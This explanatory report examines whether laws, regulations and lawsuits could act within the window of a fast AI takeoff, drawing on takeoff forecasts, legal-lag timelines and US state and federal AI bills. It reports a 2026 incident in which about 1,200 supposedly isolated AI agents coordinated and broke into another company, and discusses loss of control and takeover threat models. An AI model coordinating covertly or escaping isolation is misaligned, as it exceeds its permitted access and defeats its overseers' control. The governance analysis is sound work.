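# Whether law can keep pace with a fast AI takeoff: how long legislation, regulation and litigation take

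## The question and the terms it depends on

Whether law can keep pace with a fast AI takeoff is a question in AI governance, the field that studies how governments, courts and companies can direct the development of artificial intelligence. The question arises because many researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI systems able to do AI research could build better AI systems, which would do the research faster still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a speed-up in which years of progress would happen in months or less. Legislatures, agencies and courts usually need years to act. If AI development does speed up this much and lawmaking does not, a government could start writing a rule for one kind of AI and finish after a quite different kind exists.

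This raises two questions. The first is whether any statute, regulation, lawsuit or government order would change what the leading developer does early enough to affect the outcome of a fast takeoff. The second is whether a developer could escape regulation just by delaying it. If the takeoff lasts about a year, a delay of a year would be enough, and the people who can postpone rules, such as a committee chair or the head of an agency, would be far more valuable to that developer than they are to an ordinary company.

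The two questions are somewhat in tension, because nobody needs to delay a law that would arrive too late anyway.

### Takeoff and its speeds

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at key work to far beyond it. The version that now gets the most attention is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, without needing more chips. This matters for timing because chip factories take years to build, whereas a developer can use improved software in the next round of research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues note.

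The usual way of sorting takeoffs by speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The book covers how long an AI system would take to go from the ability of an ordinary human adult to vastly more than the combined ability of humanity, and what people would have time to do meanwhile.

A slow takeoff, in Bostrom's sense, lasts decades or centuries, and ordinary politics can cope with it. There is time to replace approaches that fail and to train new experts. Groups that are losing out can organise, and governments can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom thinks early preparation has little point in this case because better solutions will emerge along the way.

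A fast takeoff in the same scheme lasts minutes, hours or days. It could be over before anyone notices anything unusual, and the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand. At the slowest end of the range, someone might still manage one simple, pre-planned act, which Bostrom compares to opening the briefcase that a president uses to order a nuclear strike.

The moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, is the most interesting case for law. People have some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation or solve hard coordination problems. Bostrom argues that nobody could build a new political system or surveillance regime in that time, but governments could apply existing ones to the new problem. The work might stay secret, known only to a few insiders, although a state whose intelligence services were already watching could nationalise a project or shut it down. The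 upheaval might disrupt a careful response, or allow a more radical one than would be possible in calmer times. Bostrom also expects small groups to have unusual opportunities to gain disproportionate influence, which bears directly on the second question.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duty under international law to regulate AI, draws the lines differently, with a slow takeoff taking years and a fast one taking months or even minutes. For legal purposes a year is the more useful cutoff, so this report uses "fast takeoff" to mean one that lasts about a year or less. Most such takeoffs fall at the quick end of Bostrom's moderate category. No parliament can respond to a takeoff that lasts only a few days, so at that speed there is little to investigate beyond the laws already in force. A nine-month takeoff leaves time for some legal acts but not all.

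Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely, but *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff through new physical technology has to explain how the necessary experiments could finish so quickly. It accepts that purely digital work can iterate much faster.

### The takeoff window

The takeoff window is the time between the start of a takeoff and the point at which outside intervention no longer changes who is in control. This window can be much shorter than the takeoff itself. Similarly, a lid can put out a pan of burning oil only in the first minute, though the kitchen may burn for another half-hour.

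The window might close because humans lose control of AI systems. It might also close because one developer or government gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override all rivals, including governments. Such a lead could settle the outcome well before those rivals are defeated. Bostrom's definition requires an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". It is hard to say whether a year's head start could produce anything like that. The window sets a deadline for law, and nobody in government would know the date.

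### Why law trails technology

The complaint that law trails technology long predates the worry about AI. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, made it in 1986. Lawyers now call it the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the problem "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is an earlier book on the subject. Andrew Askland's introduction to it describes how drafters of privacy rules write for a technology as it stands at the time, and the technology has changed by the time the rule applies.

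In a famous example from American food law, Congress in 1958 banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Scientists then thought such substances were rare, but later tests suggested that at least half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at a high enough dose. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not fix the statute until 1996.

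*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a survey of experts on European AI policy, most of whom expected AI to outpace governments over the next decade. One pointed out that the EU's AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still thought it was rushed. Another said that the claim that law lags behind technology is old and "not universally true", and that regulation exists to set out values that new technologies then have to fit.

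That objection has some historical support. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control often does catch up. Governments started cleaning up cars only after they had let millions of dirty ones onto the roads. People who want a rule often fail once or twice and succeed later, when the harm has grown large enough to see and engineers have shown that the remedy is affordable. But the article counts late control as a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. That condition more or less excludes a fast takeoff.

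The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this timing problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. For example, a town can easily move a road that is still being planned, but it learns how the road affects traffic only after building it. By then, shops have opened along the road, and their owners may vote against moving it.

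Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list his remedies in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, including keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose performance suffers less from mistakes. Most of the remedies are ways to ensure that people can still correct a bad decision.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the same dilemma as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned more bluntly about waiting, saying that a sudden leap in capabilities could make mitigation impossible.

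### What a fast takeoff adds

In the ordinary pacing problem, each year of delay does more harm. If a rule on car exhausts arrives ten years late, many people's health has already suffered, but the rule still cleans the air from then on. In a fast takeoff, there is only a limited window for a rule to take effect, and one that arrives a month after it closes may not bind anyone who matters.

A fast takeoff also changes Collingridge's dilemma. Most technologies go through a period, often years long, when people know enough to act and can still do so without too much disruption. A fast takeoff could shrink that period to weeks or eliminate it. Regulators could also lose control for a different reason. Cars became hard to regulate because voters and industries depended on them, a political obstacle of the kind that sometimes shifts. After a takeoff, the obstacle could be that the developer is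 more capable than the state trying to regulate it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes what would have happened if the events of the past century had run ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose a reply to Khrushchev's ultimatum. A real speed-up would be worse because it would be uneven. People would still think and learn at the old rate, and many institutions would keep to fixed schedules. It would be as if technology advanced at its normal pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

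AI could also help governments. Forethought's paper says that AI advisers might improve decisions a good deal, but that human brains and institutional calendars will probably remain the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues want governments to start bringing AI into policy work now. They also give reasons why there might be more time than the alarming scenario suggests. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, and new technologies still need experiments, supply chains and compliance with regulations. Existing law could therefore slow things down enough for new law to arrive.

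Even so, their main advice is to make preparations in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because they expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking. In legal terms, that means relying on standing rules, which are duties or powers already in law before the event that triggers them. For example, a building code requires sprinklers before any fire starts.

### The four parts of legal lag

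Legal lag is the time between an event that calls for a rule and the day the rule changes what a developer does. The signing of a law can come near the middle of that period, though headline writers tend to treat it as the end.

Suppose a company leaves a thousand rental scooters on a city's pavements one morning, and people start getting hurt. The durations below are invented, but the sequence is typical.

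| Part of the lag | Starts when | Ends when | The scooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | the event happens | someone with power to act learns of it | six weeks, until hospitals report the injuries |
| Deciding | that person learns of it | a binding rule exists | four months of hearings and a vote on a speed limit |
| Surviving challenge | the rule exists | no court order blocks it | two months, while a judge suspends the limit |
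| Compliance | the rule can take effect | conduct changes | one month to reprogram the scooters |

The total is eight and a half months. For scooters the price of that is some broken wrists.

With AI, noticing may be the hardest part to shorten. Unlike scooters, which are visible in the street, a takeoff would begin with internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own unreleased models, including for AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that this could go a long way without anyone outside seeing it. They find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify which indicators a company has to report. They also describe a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be working in isolation from one another, coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Unlike that break-in, a sudden acceleration of research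 inside a developer's own data centres would have no outside victim.

The time needed to decide varies more than the time needed for any other part. A new statute can take years, and so can rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency uses a power given by statute to make binding regulations. A few kinds of government order take only hours.

Surviving challenge adds no delay if nobody sues or if the judge leaves the rule in force during the case. The danger for a regulator is a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks an action while the lawsuit about it continues. In a fast takeoff, the final ruling might matter little to a developer that had won an injunction.

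How long compliance takes depends on what the rule demands. A company can obey an order to stop a training run the same afternoon, but its engineers need months to build new monitoring systems. Somebody also has to check that the company has complied, and if the work is internal, this is difficult for the same reason that noticing the problem was.

The parts of the lag can overlap. A company may start reprogramming its scooters while its lawyers are still in court, or slow them down as soon as it sees the draft rule, so the sum of the parts is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. If the takeoff prompts the rule, the whole lag has to fit inside the takeoff window for law to arrive in time. If an accident with a weaker model prompted it earlier, some of the lag has already passed when the takeoff begins. A standing rule removes most of the time spent deciding, and perhaps the court fight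 as well if judges have already upheld it, which leaves noticing and compliance.

### Holding rules off

Regulatory capture occurs when those who make or enforce rules serve the regulated firms instead of the public, whether or not anyone is bribed. For example, a restaurant inspector might never look behind the fridges of the biggest chain in town because he hopes to get a job there.

In this debate, regulatory capture usually appears as a result of delay. Skladany warns in *Adaptive AI Laws* that lawmakers who wait too long may find that the technology has created new billionaires ready to capture whatever regulation comes next. In a fast takeoff, much less influence could be enough, since it would have to last only as long as the takeoff window, and it could add to any part of the lag. An agency could ask no questions about internal use, a committee could schedule one more hearing, a government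 lawyer could defend a rule half-heartedly, or a regulator could grant a 90-day extension. Officials can do any of these things without publicly opposing the rule, and from outside each looks much like ordinary slowness.

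## How fast a takeoff could be

The speed of a takeoff depends mainly on the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion. Software here means algorithms, training data and anything else that gets more ability out of the same chips. Each software improvement gives a company better automated researchers, or more of them for the same money, and they find the next improvement sooner.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how fast this loop would run. They start from the day a company deploys AI that can do all of its research. They assume that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the human and think 30 times as fast. This gives it 900 times as much research labour, but no more chips. They also assume that the company never pauses to understand what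 is happening, check that new systems are safe or assess legal risk. Their results therefore estimate how fast a developer could go if neither caution nor law slowed it down.

### Whether improvements get harder to find

The loop does not have to speed up, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work. Each improvement adds to the capacity for AI research, but progress accelerates only if that capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

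Davidson and Houlden capture this with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. They count as a doubling any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as good, which supplies four times the AI labour, and the company completes the next doubling of effort faster than the last. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort improves software by only about 40%, and the next doubling of effort takes longer.

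How sharply it accelerates depends on a further number, *p*, which measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. The rule is:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

Davidson and Houlden's median for *p* is 0.3, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and share the same chips. With that value and an *r* of 2.5, each doubling of software takes about 12% less time than the one before, so the pace of progress doubles after five or six doublings. Each doubling takes only about 3% less time if *r* is 1.2, and 15% more if *r* is 0.6.

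In reality, *r* would not stay constant. Software can only improve so far, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden therefore lower *r* by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. On their median inputs, progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

### Three uncertain inputs

Davidson and Houlden think that the 900-fold increase in labour would initially make software research only 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They base this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that AI progress as a whole would go 2 to 20 times faster. The researchers' answers were nearly three times as high when they estimated each source of the speed-up separately. A standard economic formula gives a speed-up of 15 times for software. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes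 a factor of 2.8, and having each of them think 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below most of these figures because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

The estimate of *r* starts from a measurement by Epoch AI, a research organisation. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 2.8 because efficient training also yields more capable models, and to 4 for improvements that developers make after training. They then cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments has stopped growing in their scenario, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get ever larger machines to test new ideas on, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. This median rests on one measurement and five adjustments,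 and is just above the threshold at which progress speeds up rather than slows down. Their full range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress accelerates at first at about 60%.

The last input is how much training efficiency can improve before it reaches its limit, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Each factor of ten is worth about a year of AI progress at recent rates. They reason that the first fully automated researcher would learn 100 to a million times less efficiently than a human, so catching up would account for two to six factors of ten. AI could then improve on human learning in several ways. A brain sees very little data for its size, and much of what a scientist experiences in a lifetime has nothing to do with science. AI systems could also share what they know directly instead of talking. The paper's guesses for these improvements multiply to 4 to 14 further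 factors of ten, but it lowers the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed implausibly high. The total gain would be far larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that training a model like GPT-2 became about a hundred times more efficient in three years, and it found no much bigger gain over any period.

### The results

Davidson and Houlden drew random values for the inputs many times and counted how often a given amount of progress occurred within a given time.

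| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These probabilities are for what happens after a company fully automates its research. They do not include the chance that a company ever does so, or does so by a particular date.

About three years separated GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely stay on topic for a page, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a model that could reason through hard problems in science and mathematics. A takeoff would add a jump of that size to systems that already match the best human AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six years of progress could turn 30,000 expert-level AI systems, each thinking 30 times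 as fast as a person, into 30 million far more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast.

The figures measure overall AI progress, from both software and chips, although only software improves in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to each, so software has to improve six times as fast as usual to produce three years of overall progress in one year. Progress would be faster if the supply of chips kept growing during the takeoff, as it probably would.

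The 60% comes mainly from the paper's range for the initial speed-up. A steady sixfold speed-up would be enough, and the range gives about a 60% chance of at least that. The feedback loop hardly changes the figure, because the simulations in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows. The loop matters far more in the bottom right of the table. Ten years of progress in four months would need software to improve 60 times as fast as usual, nearly double the highest initial speed-up in the range, so progress must accelerate in every simulation that gets there.

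The paper also tests two variations. The first accounts for AI companies having to train new models before they can benefit from better software, which changes the chances by a couple of percentage points at most. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, although this variation also assumes more room for improvement.

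### How far the inputs are guesses

Critics complained that the paper's simulation and several pages of equations made its forecast look better founded than it is. The range for the initial speed-up comes largely from asking a handful of people to guess. The paper also says that improvements to the brain's basic learning method might be worth a factor of 3 to 30, and one critic asked why the factor couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since known physics rules out neither.

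One author replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it tries to estimate each input in several ways. The author largely agreed with the critic about the distance to the ceiling, saying that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation and that a wider range would put more weight on very dramatic takeoffs. But the author thought the paper did contain some evidence about size. Ten years of progress would require a ten-billion-fold gain in efficiency, more than most technologies have achieved in their history, and *r* could easily fall below 1 along the way.

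The critic seems right about the ceiling, but it mainly affects the chance of ten or more years of progress in one year. It has much less effect on the 60% chance of three years of progress in one, because even the lowest ceiling in the simulations allows six. That estimate depends more on the initial speed-up, which is also mostly a matter of opinion, though about something closer to AI researchers' daily work. It is reasonable to plan for three years of progress in one without treating 60% as a measured frequency.

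### The AI 2027 forecast and its revision

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) wrote *Takeoff Forecast* for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next with no help from AI and no additional chips. Then they estimated how much AI at each level would speed up the work, and ran simulations in which the speed-up grew as AI advanced. They assumed the first milestone, a superhuman coder, would arrive in March 2027.

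| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software research | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence at every mental task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

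The whole sequence takes about thirteen months, which puts their median at the edge of a fast takeoff. But their 80% range for the last milestone runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and their range for how long humans would need for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note saying the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there is not enough evidence to do otherwise. Davidson and Houlden calculate that their own model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the AI 2027 median.

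Kokotajlo and Lifland have since replaced the model, and in 2026 they and a third forecaster revised the new one to allow for the time a company needs to train an AI model before it benefits from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden had found that the same allowance made almost no difference, so the two groups disagree on a fairly basic point. The third forecaster also adds a six-month minimum to a quarter of the simulated takeoffs, to represent delays that a simple model would leave out. Other adjustments would make takeoffs faster. None of these simulations includes AI speeding up the design and manufacture of chips, and including it would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely.

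The forecast starting date has moved too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind AI 2027, reports that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. When the forecasters later compared their original scenario with events, they judged that the world was moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

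The forecasters also say that their forecasts describe development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by a government. Anyone who uses their takeoff dates to conclude that law would come too late is therefore assuming that law won't slow development before then.

### Chips and experiments

The main technical objection to a fast takeoff is that researchers have to test their ideas and tests need chips, so adding researchers without adding chips would not speed up progress proportionally.

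Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would do the programming part of research about 100 times as fast as people do, but they expect research as a whole to go only 5 times as fast, because somebody still has to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Davidson and Houlden also include a bottleneck, since the supply of chips in their scenario is fixed while the labour grows. But their formula assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing chips at the same rate however lopsided the mixture becomes, which they flag as an important assumption. If there is a point beyond which more thinking is useless without more experiments, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research stalls there.

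AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought they would make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the chips, which is some evidence that clever research can make up for much of a shortage of computing power. AI systems might run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they waste a training run, and stop unpromising tests early. However, the interviews were about human researchers. In the scenario, each AI researcher would have a thirtieth of a human researcher's share of chips while thinking 30 times as fast, and nobody has worked under those conditions.

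Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms by more than about a factor of ten. On Davidson and Houlden's scale, that is roughly one year of AI progress, so if Erdil and Barnett are right, software alone would not produce three years of progress in one. The two sides disagree about how far thinking can substitute for experiments, and the interviews are too far removed from the situation to settle the question.

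### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a fast takeoff. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades after they were invented to change how people live and work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that even an AI that can improve its own design would face many limits, because those limits lie outside the system. For example, an AI might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it worked.

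Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out that a very different world might come later, but they say it is too far off for anyone to usefully anticipate or prepare for. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to overturn most claims about what AI cannot do.

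The two camps are partly talking about different things. A company improving software in its own data centre faces few outside limits except the supply of chips, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does little to rule out three years of software progress in one year. Their argument is stronger against the idea that such progress would quickly give the company power over the outside world, which would require factories, money and the cooperation of many people. If they are right about that, the takeoff window could stay open well after the software has made rapid progress.

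They also say these outside limits *should* exist. Licences, inspections and liability help stop a company from deploying a new system everywhere at once, so their forecast of slow change partly assumes that law works.

### How much of AI research AI does now

Until recently, most evidence about automated research concerned programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* provides some evidence about judgement. It describes an internal test of deciding what to do next at difficult points in real research projects, in which Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

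Code is a poor measure of research speed, though. If a researcher spends half the day on work other than coding, and more code can't replace that work, even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has tried to infer the speed-up in research from the growth in Anthropic's code, but some colleagues at METR dispute the assumptions. Engineers who can write code easily may just test more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

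In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It would track how much of AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The figure was below 1% in February.

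A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then examined how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where AI does most of the task from a general instruction under human supervision. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

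The model graded its own maker's use of it, which is an obvious weakness. Still, grading alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, provided that Anthropic used the same method both times. The share of work that AI leads does not measure the pace of progress. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else went at the old speed, research would go only about a third faster.

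METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark scores behind this estimate had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

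With models from all developers included, the figure dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Which explanation is right matters for judging whether one developer can pull away from the rest.

The public cannot check much of this, because METR had to let Anthropic redact confidential information, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public estimates had been slightly lower. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its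 early warning threshold in July.

AI has started to speed up its own development, with people still involved. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon. A doubled pace means that the past year brought roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate. That is not far below the three years in Davidson and Houlden's table, but it reflects both better software and more chips, and the estimate is based on benchmark scores from a single company.

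### Turning years of progress into a pace

These forecasts are easier to compare with a legal timetable when expressed as multiples of the recent pace of progress. Three years of progress in twelve months is three times the recent pace, and the same progress in four months is nine times. Ten years of progress is 10 times the recent pace if it takes twelve months and 30 times if it takes four.

If a court case adds two months to the legal lag, AI advances in that time by what used to take six months at three times the recent pace, or a year and a half at nine times. The higher multiple describes a four-month burst, and the table gives no evidence that the burst would continue. Applying it to an eight-month delay assumes six years of progress, which is a much stronger claim than the three years in the burst.

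"Recent" also refers to different periods. Davidson and Houlden compare with 2020–2024, and METR compares with a period that ended in October 2025. If a company is already going twice as fast as it used to, three times the old pace would be only 50% faster than its current pace, and officials might not notice the change.

An average speed also doesn't show whether progress is accelerating. Suppose that AI progresses at the old pace for three months, then at two, three and six times that pace for three months each. The average over the year is three times the old pace. Halfway through, a legislator would have seen nine months of progress in six and might reasonably have scheduled hearings for the autumn, but half of the year's progress would come in the last three months. Progress could instead be fastest at the start, while officials are still finding out about it, if full automation brings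 a sudden jump in speed and improvements then get harder to find.

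## How long statutes and regulations take

Congress has passed a major law in a single day and has left other proposals unfinished for decades. No US law sets a minimum time for making a statute, but any unfinished bill dies at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced.

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which goes to a committee whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a vote. Most bills get no further. If the committee approves the bill, the leaders of the chamber decide whether and when the full membership votes. In the Senate it usually takes 60 of the 100 members to end debate, so a minority can block most bills. The House and Senate must then pass identical wording. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

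Under House rules, members are supposed to have 72 hours to read a bill, and ending debate in the Senate against determined opposition takes several days. But a House majority can waive the 72 hours, and the Senate can skip nearly all of its waits if no senator objects. How long a statute takes to pass therefore depends almost entirely on politics. A statute takes effect when the president signs it unless its text names a later date. Laws that regulate companies usually name one to give the companies time to prepare.

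Even a popular bill can take about two years to take full effect. As of June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the first version in June 2024 and the Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The sponsors had to start again in January 2025. The House then passed the bill 409 to 2, and the president signed it on 19 May 2025. Websites had a year from then to set up a way of removing such images, so their deadline came 23 months after Cruz introduced the first version.

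### AI bills in Congress

Rules for AI developers have many more opponents, as do attempts to stop states from making them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, an attempt at preemption (federal law displacing state law on the same subject). The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were trying again by November. Congress did not pass that version either. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

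On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

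Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would require audits and incident reports from developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. It had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

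House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had still not released the text.

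The revision would let states keep laws that are stricter than the federal one. ARI, an advocacy group, had objected that the July version would preempt state laws immediately but rely on private auditors that would take years to set up. During those years, developers could have faced less oversight than before the bill passed. If stricter state laws survive, that gap in oversight would be much smaller.

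Congress has until 3 January 2027 to pass the bill. After that it expires and does not carry over to the next Congress (Library of Congress, 2020), so supporters have to introduce a new bill and restart the process (Congressional Research Service, 2021). They can copy the old text, which keeps the drafting and most of the bargains they have struck, but committee votes on the old bill no longer count.

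The next House will have a Democratic majority. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects more support for strict AI rules but notes that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Even if a new version moved as fast as the second TAKE IT DOWN bill, it would not become law until May 2027, and any time for companies to prepare would come after that.

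### State legislatures

States have moved faster. According to Broadband Breakfast, the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A Connecticut committee held a hearing on SB 5, a broad AI bill, on 4 March 2026. The legislature had passed it by 7 May, and the governor signed it despite CCIA's request for a veto.

California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, took just under a year to go from introduction to taking effect. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener had first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, the process took almost 23 months.

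California's constitution sets more of the timetable than federal law does. Legislators normally have to wait 30 days before acting on a new bill, and an ordinary law takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after enactment. Legislators can waive the 30-day wait with a three-quarters vote and make a law take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote.

In New York, legislators introduced the RAISE Act, a similar law, in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul spent six months negotiating changes and signed it in December, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The legislature took three months to pass the bill, and the negotiations and the time given to companies to prepare added another 19.

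One party controls both chambers and the governorship in California and New York, and neither state senate has an equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold. That probably explains much of the difference. Even so, California's governor vetoed a bill, and bargaining in New York took half a year.

### The EU AI Act and its postponement

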